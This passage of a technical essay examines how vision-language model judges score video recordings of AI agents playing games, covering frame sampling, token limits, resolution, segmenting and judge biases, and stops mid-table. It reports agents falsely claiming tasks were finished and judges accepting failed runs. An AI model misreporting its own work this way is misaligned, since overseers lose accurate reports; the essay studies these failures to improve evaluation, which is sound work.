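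GameVerse's score is easier to interpret than PlaySuite's, because 50 always means the agent reached half of the milestones on a known list. The list for Red Dead Redemption 2 covers only the first chapter, and its ten milestones count equally however long each one takes, so a score of 50 there doesn't mean the agent finished half of the game or did half of the work. The method may be unavailable for thousands of obscure games, since many of them probably have no expert walkthrough online.

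### One false event can lift the whole score

PlaySuite's prompt tells the judge that watching more footage "can only ADD events, never remove them". This makes sense if the judge is always right, since an agent that opened a door at 2:40 has still opened it at 5:00. But it also makes the judge's mistakes permanent. If the judge mistakes a colorful menu for a victory screen at any point, the run jumps to level 4, and nothing else in the video can lower the score.

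The risk grows with the length of the video. Suppose that each frame has a small probability p of producing a false event, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false event in n frames is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 300, the number of frames in a five-minute run at one frame per second, this gives

P = 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

A judge that is right about 99.9% of frames would report something that isn't there in about a quarter of 300-frame runs. With 60 frames the chance is about 6%, and with 1,000 it is about 63%. To keep it at 1% for 300 frames, the judge could make only one error in about 30,000 frames.

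Longer videos also help the judge find real events, at least those that happen repeatedly. If an agent picks up five coins and the judge has a 30% chance of missing each one, it misses all five only about 0.2% of the time. Both effects raise the score, so an agent may get a higher level just because its run was longer. PlaySuite limits this by giving all itch.io runs the same length.

The 0.1% error rate per frame is only an illustration, and it is too high for PlaySuite's own judge. The agent ShowUI-2B reached level 2 or higher in 8.4% of its itch.io runs. Even if all of those results were false, the error rate per frame would be about 0.03%. It could be higher for better agents, whose videos contain more that a judge might mistake for progress. Other video judges may be much less accurate. In *SWE-Game* (2026), one missed about a quarter of the defects in games built by AI.

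Errors in a real video also aren't independent, because the judge receives the frames together and fills in the form once, and a misleading screen may stay up for several seconds. If false events came in bursts of ten frames, the same average of 0.1% would affect only about 3% of runs. *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models* (2026) found that false events came mainly from models mixing up different parts of a video, and less from a general tendency to say yes. In a game recording, such a model might combine the score from one attempt with the score from the next and report an increase. The number of restarts and scene changes could then matter more than the number of frames.

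The tendency may depend on how researchers use the model. *ROVER* (2025) tested several ways of having a VLM describe videos of physical tasks frame by frame. With two of them, the model was likely to report an event whether or not it had happened, and with one of those two, it often reported real events too early. If the score depends only on whether an event happened, an early report doesn't make it wrong unless the recording ends before the event finishes.

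GameVerse's rule is less sensitive than PlaySuite's to a single mistake, because wrongly crediting one milestone in a list of ten adds only 10 points. Suppose an agent does nothing, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering yes to each question. GameVerse's rule would give the agent 1% of the maximum score on average. PlaySuite's would give it about 2.7%, even counting only mistakes about the events that lead to levels 2, 3 and 4. The scores differ because PlaySuite scores the best event the judge reports, while GameVerse averages over the whole list.

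Another option is to require milestones in order. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 adventure games, has an AI agent operate the game to check the milestones. In 11 of the games, the checker stops at the first milestone the player hasn't reached. In the other 23, the game keeps a running record, such as the number of suspects found, so the checker can count all the milestones at once.

Stopping the count at the first milestone not marked as reached would keep some of a video judge's false positives from raising the score, but it would make false negatives lower the score more. Say an agent reaches the first four of ten milestones. If the judge wrongly adds the ninth, a simple count gives 5/10, while the stopping rule correctly gives 4/10. If the judge overlooks the second, the simple count gives 3/10 and the stopping rule only 1/10. The stopping rule also penalizes players who reach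 the milestones in a different order.

PlaySuite's form allows a milder check. A report of a victory screen is suspicious if the same form shows no player control, no new area and no score increase. The scoring program could send such runs to a person, who would need to look only at the moment the judge named.

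## Which frames should the judge see?

A video judge scores a recording from a sample of its frames. MCU's judge gets one frame in thirty. If the judge fails to report an event, either the deciding moment fell between sampled frames (a sampling miss) or the judge received that moment and misread it (a reading error).

Suppose an event has a probability q of appearing in the judge's frames, and the judge recognizes it with probability r when it does. Then

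P(reported) = q × r

With q = 1/3 and r = 0.6, the judge reports the event 20% of the time. Switching to a model that never misreads a frame would raise this to 33%, the most any model can achieve with the same frames. A good model can sometimes infer what happened between frames, for example when one frame shows a tree and the next shows a log in the agent's inventory, but in that case the sampled frames include evidence of the event.

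A person can find out which kind of error occurred by looking at only the frames the judge received. If the event isn't visible in those frames, a better model won't fix the error.

### How long does the evidence stay on screen?

The usual method is even sampling, which takes one frame every s seconds. The interval s is the stride. If the evidence of an event is visible for d seconds, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

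P(caught) = min(1, d/s)

This assumes that the event's timing is independent of the sampling times. An event that begins between two frames is visible in the next frame only if it begins less than d seconds before that frame, which is true for a fraction d/s of the possible starting times.

MCU samples a frame every 1.5 seconds, so the judge sees a half-second event one time in three. PlaySuite samples a frame every second, which raises the chance to one in two.

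Whether the sampled frames capture an event depends on how long the evidence stays on screen, which may be much longer than the event itself. Picking up a coin takes an instant, but the counter may show the new total for the rest of the run. A finished snow golem can remain in view for minutes. A blow from an enemy, a pop-up message or a death followed by an instant restart may leave no visible trace. Most of PlaySuite's milestones leave lasting evidence, so its stride is less of a problem than the half-second figure suggests. A "level clear" message is an exception in some games, though sampling one frame per second is sure to capture it if it stays up for a full second.

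Some judgments need more than one frame. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, test robot-control models inside an AI-generated video simulation. They tell their judge not to declare success from a single frame, and to check in neighboring frames that the robot really reached the goal and that the result is stable. The chance of getting at least two frames of something is

P(two or more) = min(1, max(0, d/s − 1))

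At one frame per second, a goal state that is visible for 1.5 seconds appears in two frames only half the time. It has to stay visible for two seconds to always appear in two frames.

Sampling can also hide the order of events. If two events happen g seconds apart, the chance of a frame between them is min(1, g/s). In the snow golem task, where the pumpkin has to go on last, an agent might place the pumpkin and then a snow block 0.6 seconds later. MCU's judge would get a frame between the two actions 40% of the time. Otherwise, both blocks would first appear in the same frame, and the structure would look correct. This is another possible explanation for the published verdict.

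The judge is less likely to miss an event that repeats, but this may not hold if the event repeats at regular intervals. For example, if a low-health warning blinks once per second and is lit for half of each second, a judge shown one frame per second would see the warning in every frame or in none. Sampling each frame at a random moment within its second would prevent this.

The right stride also depends on how fast the agent acts. In PlaySuite's main runs, the agent acts about once every three seconds of game time, and Varghese and colleagues cut out the pauses while its model computes the next move. The judge therefore gets about three frames per action. They also repeated the PyWeek games with three actions per second, which leaves one frame for every three actions. Average progress rose only from 0.862 to 0.926. Some brief results of the faster play may have fallen between frames, but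 this can't explain much of why the increase was small if the score depends mostly on lasting changes.

### How many frames fit?

A VLM converts text and pictures into tokens, and its context window limits how many it can process at once. PlaySuite's judge has a window of 65,536 tokens, of which up to 16,384 are for the answer. For a five-minute run at one frame per second, this leaves

(65,536 − 16,384) / 300 ≈ 164 tokens per frame

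before any prompt text. The frames are at most 512 by 288 pixels. If one token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, a frame of that size takes 16 × 9 = 144 tokens, and the whole video takes 43,200. About 6,000 tokens are then left for the prompt, which includes the game's description and controls. The exact number depends on the model, but Varghese and colleagues also put the video at tens of thousands of tokens per request.

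Within a fixed token budget, more frames mean less detail in each. Sampling twice per second would leave 82 tokens per frame, enough for a picture of about 384 by 216 pixels. Doubling the width and height would use 576 tokens per frame. Only 85 frames would then fit, or one every 3.5 seconds, and the judge would see a half-second event 14% of the time.

A ten-hour run at one frame per second has 36,000 frames, so the same window would leave only 1.4 tokens for each. Keeping 164 tokens per frame would take about 5.9 million tokens, or 120 windows. If the judge still gets 300 frames, they are two minutes apart. The table shows the probability that at least one of those frames captures an event, depending on how long the evidence stays visible.

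| Sampling | Stride | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaySuite | 1 s | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| MCU | 1.5 s | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 frames from one hour | 12 s | 4% | 17% | 100% |
| 300 frames from ten hours | 120 s | 0.4% | 1.7% | 25% |

With only 300 frames from ten hours of Minecraft, a judge could detect that the agent had built a large house if it spent enough time nearby. The judge would probably miss the agent crafting its first pickaxe. Researchers have scored runs of this length from the game state instead.

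With a larger window that holds a million tokens of video, at 144 per frame, the judge could receive about 6,900 frames of the ten-hour run, or one every 5.2 seconds. It would still miss nine out of ten half-second events. Some VLMs accept a whole video file, which is more convenient but doesn't avoid the problem, because the software in front of the model normally still selects frames and reduces them to a limited number of tokens.

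Compute is less of an obstacle. At the speed of PlaySuite's judge, 120 five-minute videos, or ten hours of footage, would take about 26 minutes on one GPU. A researcher could therefore have the judge look at a ten-hour run at one frame per second, but only in separate segments.

### Resolution and small text

A well-timed frame doesn't help if the judge can't read the part that matters. Suppose a game renders at 1920 by 1080 pixels and shows the score in digits 20 pixels high. Shrinking the frame to 512 by 288 leaves the digits about five pixels high, so a 3 may look like an 8. A better model can't recover the lost detail, although someone might call this a reading error because the frame was in the sample.

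PlaySuite's scoring rule depends on reading score counters and "level clear" messages, so resolution may have lowered agents' scores in individual games. But it probably isn't the main reason scores differ between genres. The low scores on adventure games, which Varghese and colleagues define to include visual novels and interactive fiction, are consistent with unreadable text, but strategy and simulation games scored highest even though they often have plenty of small numbers.

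Zheng and colleagues report that the agents in MCU play from a picture of 640 by 360 pixels. At 32 by 32 pixels per token, each frame takes about 225 tokens. PlaySuite's window would hold 218 such frames, or one every 1.4 seconds of a five-minute run. This is close to MCU's stride, so the judge can have the same view as the agent, at least for short recordings.

Two judges can also receive different images from the same frames, because the frames may be resized first. One 2026 study that used InternVL3, an open VLM, to judge robot videos resized every frame to 448 by 448 pixels. This would make a Minecraft frame 30% narrower and 24% taller. The added height contains no new detail, and letters that were already narrow become narrower.

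Adding an enlarged crop of the part with the text is a remedy that uses fewer tokens than sending larger frames. If the score counter fits in a strip of 256 by 64 pixels at full resolution, the strip adds 16 tokens, which brings a PlaySuite frame from 144 to 160. That just fits, but it leaves little room for the prompt. Someone also has to locate the counter in each game, which is easy for one game but a lot of work for thousands. Text recognition on the original frames, of the kind SIMA 2's evaluators used, would also avoid the shrinking.

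Evidence from outside games is hard to interpret. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 VLMs as judges of agents that operate computers and phones. On the harder cases, the judges did worst on Windows, where the researchers had switched between 2K and 4K screens, and best on phones. Tiny text on large screens could be part of the reason, but the judges also had much more to keep track of on Windows, where some tasks took a hundred steps, compared with around a dozen for phone tasks.

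### Only the last frames

When a task is about reaching a final state, showing the judge only the end takes the least compute. OSReward's judges receive the last five screenshots by default, along with a text record of the agent's actions and stated reasons at each step. The benchmark has 1,019 recorded attempts, and people labeled each one a success or a failure.

Sun and colleagues gave five of the judges between one and sixteen final screenshots and found that more screenshots did not improve judgments. Accuracy varied by two or three percentage points, with no trend, and all five judges were near their best with five to nine screenshots. Replacing the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first and the last two, changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

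Each change to the pictures altered 5% to 7% of the individual verdicts (about 50 to 70 of the 1,019), but the average changed little because the improvements and mistakes roughly canceled out. Running the same judge repeatedly on the same input, with some randomness in its answers, changed 6% to 9%. Many of the altered verdicts were probably close calls. These changes hardly matter for an average over a thousand attempts, but they matter more when each verdict serves as a training signal.

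The text record probably explains why the number of screenshots made so little difference. Removing it lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. A judge that can read "clicked Save, then closed the window" doesn't need a screenshot of either step. Most game judges don't get a text record. PlaySuite's judge, for example, gets the video and some facts about the game, but not the agent's actions or reasoning. OSReward's result is therefore weak evidence that frame selection doesn't matter for games. A better test would vary the number of screenshots with the text removed.

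The same study describes a category of judge errors in which something went wrong partway through an attempt but left no trace in the final screens or the agent's closing statement. On OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks, average accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 on attempts longer than 16 steps, and the false positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37. Sun and colleagues argue that five final screenshots aren't enough to confirm that a long task is complete. That is plausible, but long tasks are probably also harder to judge with every screenshot available. Repeating the one-to-sixteen test on only the long attempts would help separate the two explanations.

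Another problem with games is that the last frames may not show the result. A person using a computer often finishes with the document or web page open, but an agent that has decorated a cave may spend its last ten seconds outside, looking at a tree. In the invented platform game from the previous section, the last five frames would show the agent jumping against a wall, with the coin counter at 1. Without an earlier frame, the judge couldn't know that the counter started at 0.

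Adding the first frame helps with changes like this one, but not with events in the middle that leave no trace, such as a death or a detour. For a building task, researchers could instead end each recording with a slow look around the finished structure, so that the last frames show it. This requires control over the game's camera, which is possible in Minecraft but not in most commercial games.

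### A closer look at the ending

A judge can be given evenly spaced frames plus extra frames from the end of the video. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* for a model that generates first-person videos of hands carrying out a task, such as stacking blocks. Each video has 81 frames and lasts about five seconds. The judge receives 16 evenly spaced frames, about one every third of a second, plus the final eight. Two frames are in both sets, so the judge receives 22 in total, along with the time of each.

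The video model starts with a picture of the goal, and the system fixes the last four frames to match it. Every video therefore ends with the blocks in the right place, even if they suddenly jumped there. The final eight frames include the four just before the fixed part, which can show whether the hands moved the blocks or the blocks jumped.

The study doesn't compare this method with using evenly spaced frames alone, so the benefit is uncertain. The extra frames were meant to show how natural the approach to the goal looked, but people and the judge agreed only moderately on this quality. Their rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. That was the second lowest of the five qualities they rated, and the other four ranged from 0.37 to 0.60. Approaches to a goal may be harder for both people and the judge to rate.

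An ordinary sampling formula can leave out the ending by accident. Wu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models*, had three VLMs judge AI-generated robot videos from 16 frames each. For a video of N frames, they numbered the frames from 0 and took

frame ⌊iN/16⌋ for i = 0, 1, …, 15

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula always selects the first frame, but in a video longer than 16 frames, the last frame it selects is only about fifteen sixteenths of the way through. The judges are nevertheless instructed to say how far the task had progressed by the last frame.

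Omitting the final frames made little difference in these videos, because even the longest had only 113 frames, and the formula left out the last seven, or 0.28 seconds. When the researchers added the final frame, each judge preferred their new method in one fewer of the 80 pairs and declared two or three more ties. In a five-minute game recording, however, the same formula would leave out almost 19 seconds. If a victory screen appeared only in those seconds, the judge wouldn't see it, and the winning agent would look no better than one that never won.

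Extra frames at the end are most useful when the recording stops because the agent has finished. PlaySuite's itch.io runs stop after 300 seconds, whatever is happening, so extra frames from the last few seconds would usually show nothing special and would leave fewer frames for the rest of the run.

### Splitting the recording into segments

Another way to stay within the token limit is to divide the recording, judge each segment separately, and combine the scores. Jeon and colleagues sample 30-second robot videos at one frame per second and split them into two segments of 15 frames. GPT-4o scores each segment from 0 to 5, and the video gets the higher score. If the first segment shows a success, they skip the second to save money.

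The resulting averages for eight robot-control models had a correlation of 0.989 with the models' results on real robots. This is good evidence that the whole procedure can rank models, but it doesn't show that taking the maximum is the best rule or that the scores of individual videos are right.

Taking the maximum means that if the robot puts a cup on a shelf after ten seconds and knocks it off after twenty, the video still counts as a success, and GPT-4o never sees the fall. The instruction to check that the result is stable applies only within a segment. The maximum also lets one false positive decide the score, as PlaySuite's rule does. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false success, a ten-hour run split into 120 five-minute segments would have about a 70% chance of at least one.

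Averaging the segment scores is less sensitive to one mistake than taking the maximum, but it penalizes agents for finishing early. Suppose a fast agent completes the task in the first segment and then stands still, scoring 5 and 0. A slow agent scores 2 for approaching the object and then 5 for completing the task. The fast agent averages 2.5 and the slow one 3.5, although both have a maximum of 5. Averaging makes more sense for qualities an agent should show throughout a run, such as careful movement.

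Both rules can fail when an event crosses the boundary between segments. RoboWorld's rubric requires the judge to see the robot interacting with the object before giving a 5. If the robot grasps the cup at the end of the first segment and lets go just before the second begins, one segment shows an unfinished task and the other shows a cup already in place, so the judge might not give either a 5. Overlapping the segments by a few seconds would usually solve this, though the judge would see some frames twice.

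Game milestones often depend on earlier events. PlaySuite's judge is supposed to report a new area only if that area has not appeared earlier in the video. If each segment goes to the judge separately, an agent that walks back and forth between two rooms could get credit for a new area in every segment. The judge would need a record of the areas the agent had visited, the last known score and any open objectives. An error in that record would affect all later segments.

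### Searching for key frames

Key-frame search chooses frames by their content, whereas the methods above choose them by their time in the video. A small, fast model compares every frame, or every short clip, with a description such as "a victory screen" or "the player enters a portal", and passes only the best matches to the judge. For Minecraft, MineCLIP could make this comparison, since it already measures how well a clip matches a sentence. The judge could then look at 50 promising frames in high resolution instead of 300 in low resolution.

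For a brief event with a distinctive appearance, searching every frame with a small model could be much better than sampling. At 20 frames per second, a half-second event covers about ten frames, and the search only has to find one. But the small model has to process 720,000 frames for a ten-hour run, and if it fails to recognize an event, the judge won't see it.

A search also finds only what somebody thought to look for. Rubrics and milestone lists have the same weakness, but a flexible judge can still give credit for an approach they leave out, such as making wool from string. It can't do that if the search leaves out the frames that show the approach.

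The selected frames may also make a run look better than it was. Searching for "the player enters a portal" will return the frames closest to that description, even if the agent never entered one. Those frames may show the agent standing in front of a portal, while frames of it walking away would match less well and be left out. This could make a rare false positive common, unless the judge also receives evenly spaced frames or the seconds after each match.

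Some events look unremarkable in any single frame. A score of 10 is easy to search for, but detecting an increase from 9 to 10 requires two frames. Mistakes are also hard to search for, because "the agent forgot to close the gate" describes something that didn't happen. Sampling frames at even intervals suits these questions better, because it at least gives a fair picture of how the agent spent its time.

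A simpler method is to choose frames using the agent's action log, which PlaySuite keeps for each run and which lists about 100 actions. A program could take one frame just before each action and one a moment after it. These roughly 200 frames would fit in the current budget and show the judge the immediate result of every action. The judge could still miss delayed results, such as a bomb that goes off five seconds later, so the remaining 100 frames could be evenly spaced across the video.

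### Summarizing the recording in text

Text descriptions take far fewer tokens than video. If a VLM describes each five-minute segment of a ten-hour run in about 250 tokens, the 120 descriptions total about 30,000 tokens. The model can then read them all in a second call and score the whole run. This lets it connect a key found in the first hour with a door opened in the eighth, which it couldn't do if it scored each segment separately.

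The describing model has to select details before the outcome of the run is known. If it leaves out a key, for example, the judge may not be able to tell why a door opened. Giving the describing model the rubric helps, but then it may leave out an approach that the rubric doesn't mention. Describing an event that never happened, as in *ROVER*'s descriptions, is worse than omitting one, because the judge has no frames to check the description against.

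In OSReward, the judges relied heavily on the agent's text record, which made them more accurate on average. But they also tended to accept agents' false claims that they had finished, and accepting an incomplete task accounted for two-thirds of all errors. A summary by a separate model is more independent than an agent's account of its own work, but a judge that reads only text cannot distinguish a correct summary from a wrong one stated confidently.

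A safer design would use the summaries to find evidence and the frames to confirm it. The model that writes the summaries would give a time for each event, and the judge would receive the full-resolution frames from a few seconds around the events that affect the score. PlaySuite's judge already reports such times. This check would remove false events more easily than it would recover missing ones, because the judge wouldn't check moments missing from the summary.

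Minecraft would be a good place to compare these methods, because its simulator can log when an agent crafts an item or takes damage. Researchers could give each method the same number of tokens and count how often its frames include the logged events, without running a judge. They could then run the judge on the same frames and count how many of the included events it reports. The two results would estimate q and r, and would show whether better frames or a better model would help more. PlaySuite's validation compared four judge models but did not vary the frame rate.

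## What can a judge miss or get wrong in a video?

Better sampling can't prevent every error. Some facts about a rollout never appear on the screen, so even a person watching every frame at full resolution would miss them. Researchers can learn these facts only by changing what the recording shows or consulting the game state. In other cases, the model misreads something visible or draws the wrong conclusion from it, and a better model would help.

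### Facts that never reach the screen

In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) had VLMs play popular 1990s games. They noted that these games need context that often isn't on the screen, so they gave their agent a few earlier frames and had it keep written notes. A judge has frames from the whole recording, but some information never appears in it.

Minecraft's inventory has 36 slots, and the game normally shows only nine of them, in a bar at the bottom of the screen. If those nine are full when the agent picks up a diamond, the diamond goes into one of the other 27 and stays out of sight unless the agent opens the inventory. The judge might see the pickup, but it can't confirm later that the agent still has the diamond.

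The screen also shows only what is in front of the player. In BASALT's animal pen task, an agent might lure two sheep into the pen, shut the gate and walk away, and one sheep might then slip out behind the agent's back through a gap in the fence. The recording would still show a finished pen with two sheep inside.

Damage can be hidden even when the damaged thing is in view. A cow flashes red when the agent hits it, but Minecraft draws no health bar above it, and a few seconds later it looks unhurt. The player's own health is on the screen, but if the agent loses two hearts while facing a wall, the video may not show the source of the damage, which the game state records.

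A video also can't show whether the agent intended a good result. If the task is to find a cave and the agent falls into one through a hole in the dark, it has succeeded, but this is weak evidence that it could find another. Repeating the task in different worlds helps rule out luck. An agent with a 20% chance of stumbling into a cave in any one world will do so in five out of five only 0.03% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with an agent like VPT, which may make a ladder in every world out of habit.

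When a video hides a fact, the judge makes an error only if it guesses. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 181 office-style tasks on Windows computers and used a VLM to check milestones. Two people then checked 518 of the milestones, from 100 tasks. They usually agreed with the judge, and most disagreements came from what the screenshots showed. The judge sometimes reported a success when another window covered the result, because the history of the run suggested that the action had worked. It also denied some real successes because the right state appeared only briefly before the agent minimized or switched the window. The paper doesn't report how common each error was.

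In Minecraft, a judge could easily assume a result that the video doesn't show, or overlook one that was later undone. An agent might click on the recipe for a ladder and close the menu, and the judge might assume that the ladder exists. Or an agent might fill a bucket with water and empty it again, and the judge might report that it never had any water. Letting the judge answer "not visible", like the option to abstain in *3D GameDev Arena*, would help with the ladder. For the bucket, the milestone "the agent filled the bucket at some point" would be clearer than "the bucket is full", which could refer to the end of the recording.

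### The order of events

In *ViSTa Dataset*, Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether VLMs can follow a sequence of actions. They collected more than 4,000 videos, including over 3,000 from a simulated home, over 900 from the real world (most of which they filmed themselves), and 53 from Minecraft. Each video shows one to eight actions. The model receives a video and several descriptions, and scores how well each description fits.

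In the hardest sets, all the descriptions contain the same actions in different orders. In one video, for example, someone puts a fork in a sink, turns on the water and picks up the fork. In another, the person picks up the fork first, puts it back and then turns on the water. Recognizing the fork and the sink doesn't help tell the videos apart.

GPT-4o, the model that AutoEval uses, was the only one of the three tested that did much better than always choosing the most common answer. Its score on these sets began to fall after four actions and had roughly halved by eight. On sets where the descriptions differed in other ways, even CLIP did fairly well, although the researchers averaged its frames and so removed all information about order. A judge can therefore appear to follow a sequence when it is only recognizing objects.

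These results are now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2024 they weren't a pure test of reasoning. GPT-4o received 16 frames per video, or only two per action in the longest videos, so some of its errors may have occurred because the sampled frames missed the relevant moment. The Minecraft videos also contain at most three actions.

Later models still have some trouble with order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, built a test called GridWM-Judge from MiniGrid, a set of simple puzzle worlds where an agent moves around a grid, picks up keys and opens doors. In one experiment, they numbered the frames and showed them in reverse order, which shouldn't affect whether the run succeeded. Among 1,080 pairs of verdicts from ten models, 136 correct verdicts became wrong and 92 wrong ones became correct, so 21% of the verdicts changed even though average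 accuracy fell by only four percentage points. Adding noise to the pictures changed 12%, and changing their visual style changed 9%. This evidence is only suggestive, because none of the 180 comparisons was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making so many.

### Cause and effect

The main test in GridWM-Judge uses pairs of runs in which the agent takes the same actions but gets different results. A planning program first produces a successful run, in which the agent might pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The researchers then change the world slightly, for instance by moving the goal, and replay the same actions so that the run fails. To see how much the judge depends on early visual evidence, they also make a version that hides some of it but still ends in success. The simulator confirms how each run ended.

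A judge that only checks for the usual actions will give both runs in a pair the same verdict. To judge both correctly, it has to detect that in one run the actions no longer had the desired effect. The largest version of this test has 432 pairs. In it, the judge is shown a successful example and decides whether another run achieves the same goal.

| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Both runs right |
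|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 53.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3% | 93.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Flipping a coin for each run would get 25% of the pairs right. Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same overall accuracy, 50% and 52%, but Qwen accepted every run and Claude rejected nearly all of them. A judge with a fixed answer also looks very reliable in consistency tests, because its verdict never changes. *GridWM-Judge*, an earlier paper on the same project, reports that the weaker models among its 13 gave nearly constant verdicts.

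The judges in the table had to work out the goal from the example, whereas a game judge is usually told the goal. Having to work it out may have made the test harder, but GPT-5.4 did no better in a separate test that stated the goal, where it got 31.4% of 442 pairs right.

Zhang and colleagues also asked ten models to choose, from four pictures, what the world would look like after a given action. The models scored between 17.5% and 28.2%, when guessing would give 25%. Replacing the action with a wrong one made little difference to their scores. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the action, because scores already near chance had little room to fall.

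To separate errors in reading the pictures from errors in reasoning, the researchers gave two models written facts about the run instead of pictures, leaving out the goal, the reward and the outcome. On 98 pairs, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 46.9% with pictures to 76.5% with facts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 60.2% to 92.9%. Gemini reached 99% when it had both. GPT-5.4 identified the exact goal 40.5% of the time from pictures and 90.5% of the time from facts.

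Much of what looked like poor reasoning was therefore probably poor reading of the pictures. The gain for GPT-5.4 is less certain than the number of pairs suggests, because the pairs come from only nine kinds of world. MiniGrid's pictures also consist of small symbols on a grid, which may be harder for a VLM to recognize than a Minecraft cow. OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since. But the result suggests that supplying a few facts from the game state along with the frames is an easy way to improve a judge when that state is available.

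### Similar items, counting and long sequences

When GPT-5.4 described single MiniGrid frames, it correctly identified the agent's position 90% of the time, but the contents of the square in front of the agent only 44% of the time. A judge of Minecraft videos faces a similar problem with the inventory, which is also a grid of small pictures. Stone and iron pickaxes have the same outline there and differ mainly in the color of the head, so a judge deciding whether the agent made an iron pickaxe has to rely on a few pixels.

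More detailed frames may not be enough, because a VLM can take in a detail and still leave it out of its verdict. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tests whether VLMs can copy out the contents of a dense grid, and finds that they begin to fail early. The vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, kept much more of the grid than appeared in the model's written answers.

However, some apparent failures of vision come from the way answers are generated and collected. In the MiniGrid test, a program could read only about a fifth of Gemini 3 Flash's descriptions, because the rest had the wrong format or were incomplete. After Zhang and colleagues fixed how they generated and collected the answers, the share of nearly complete descriptions rose from 9% to 45%. Anyone who tests a game judge should check for such problems before attributing its errors to poor vision.

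Judges can also miscount. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) examines VLM judges of web, desktop and robot tasks. In one case, the agent miscounted the objects in an image, and the judge approved the wrong answer because it made the same kind of mistake.

Counting in a video is harder still, because the camera moves. In MCU's cave task, the agent has ten torches. As it turns around, a torch can leave the picture and return, and the judge has to recognize that it's the same one. This takes a sense of space and motion as well as number. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) reports 660 experiments on 15 VLMs, which fell well short of people in tests of all three abilities.

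*GameplayQA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how well a model tracks what happens in a busy game. It labels recordings of multiplayer 3D games with what the player, the other players and the surrounding world are doing. There are 1.22 labels per second, more than one for every frame that PlaySuite's judge would receive. The test has 2,400 questions based on these labels, including some about several players' recordings of the same events.

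Leading VLMs did substantially worse than people. They often got the timing of events wrong, failed to match moments across recordings, or credited an action to the wrong player. They also had trouble when many decisions came close together. Even when only one agent is playing, a judge can credit it with something it didn't do. In Minecraft, zombies burn in daylight, so one may die in front of an agent that did nothing to it. A judge that doesn't connect the death with the sunrise could credit the agent with a kill.

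Failures can be easier to recognize in long runs than in short ones. On desktop tasks, Andrade and colleagues found that three judges recognized an average of 41% of the failed runs with up to ten steps, but 89% of those with more than 30. Only 2% of the long runs had succeeded, and many agents were visibly lost, for example opening one irrelevant program after another. The judges in OSReward, by contrast, were less accurate on long attempts. The difference may come from the agents, since a long run with one small mistake in the middle is probably much harder to judge than one that went wrong throughout.

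### Accepting failed runs

Judges can lean strongly toward approving whatever the agent did, a tendency Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. They had 14 models judge about 1,300 web and desktop runs. The models recognized 80% to 96% of the successful runs, but only 34% to 78% of the failed ones.

In one example, the task was to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for the product, put one in the cart without comparing prices, and stopped before paying. The judge marked the task a success and gave reasons to support its claim that the agent had acted correctly.

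These figures treat a script's check of each run as the correct answer. Such scripts can be wrong, and the researchers first corrected errors in the ones for the web tasks. The corrected scripts agreed with human labels on 98% of a separate set of runs, so script errors probably explain little of the bias.

The usual ways of improving a judge didn't do much. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks:

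- Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of failures it recognized from 44% to 47%.
- Taking the majority of eight answers gave 48%. Voting removes random mistakes, but it can't correct a judge that usually makes the same mistake.
- Restricting the answer to success or failure lowered the share to 36%. The standard prompt also allowed "partial success", which the researchers counted as a failure.

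The last result suggests a risk for graded game scores, because a judge can give doubtful runs a middle rating. Those runs earned no credit in this study, but AutoEval gives partial credit, so the same rating would raise an agent's score.

Failures by better agents were harder to recognize, probably because they look more like successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 63% of the failures of an agent built on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 47% of the failures of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar pattern as a judge. It recognized 42% of the failures of an agent built on GPT-4o and 28% of those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 agent, which suggests that the pattern isn't due to a judge favoring its own model.

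Andrade and colleagues suspect that training partly causes this bias, because people who rate a model's answers may reward it for being agreeable, but they didn't test this. The bias isn't universal, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected most of the successful runs in MiniGrid.

Small changes to the prompt can also make a judge stricter or more lenient. In another MiniGrid experiment, Claude accepted 25.5% of successful runs when it had to answer directly and 69.4% when it had to give a structured verdict. GPT-5.4 accepted 82.7% with the direct prompt but 44.9% when the prompt also asked for its reasons. It got about the same share of pairs right both times (36.7% and 39.8%), so asking for reasons mainly made it stricter. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a judge is lenient just from knowing which model it is. They have to try the exact prompt on runs they know succeeded and runs they know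 failed.

### Deciding what success looks like first

The remedy Andrade and colleagues propose, self-grounded verification, splits the judge's work into two calls to the model:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, and describes how people usually accomplish tasks of this kind. It hasn't seen anything the agent did.
2. The model receives its own description along with the whole recording, and gives a verdict.

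For the shopping task, the first call might produce a description that includes sorting the products by price, which makes it easier to notice in the second call that this step is missing. The table shows the results for four of the models, with web and desktop tasks combined.

| Judge | Failures recognized, before | Failures recognized, after | Successes recognized, before | Successes recognized, after |
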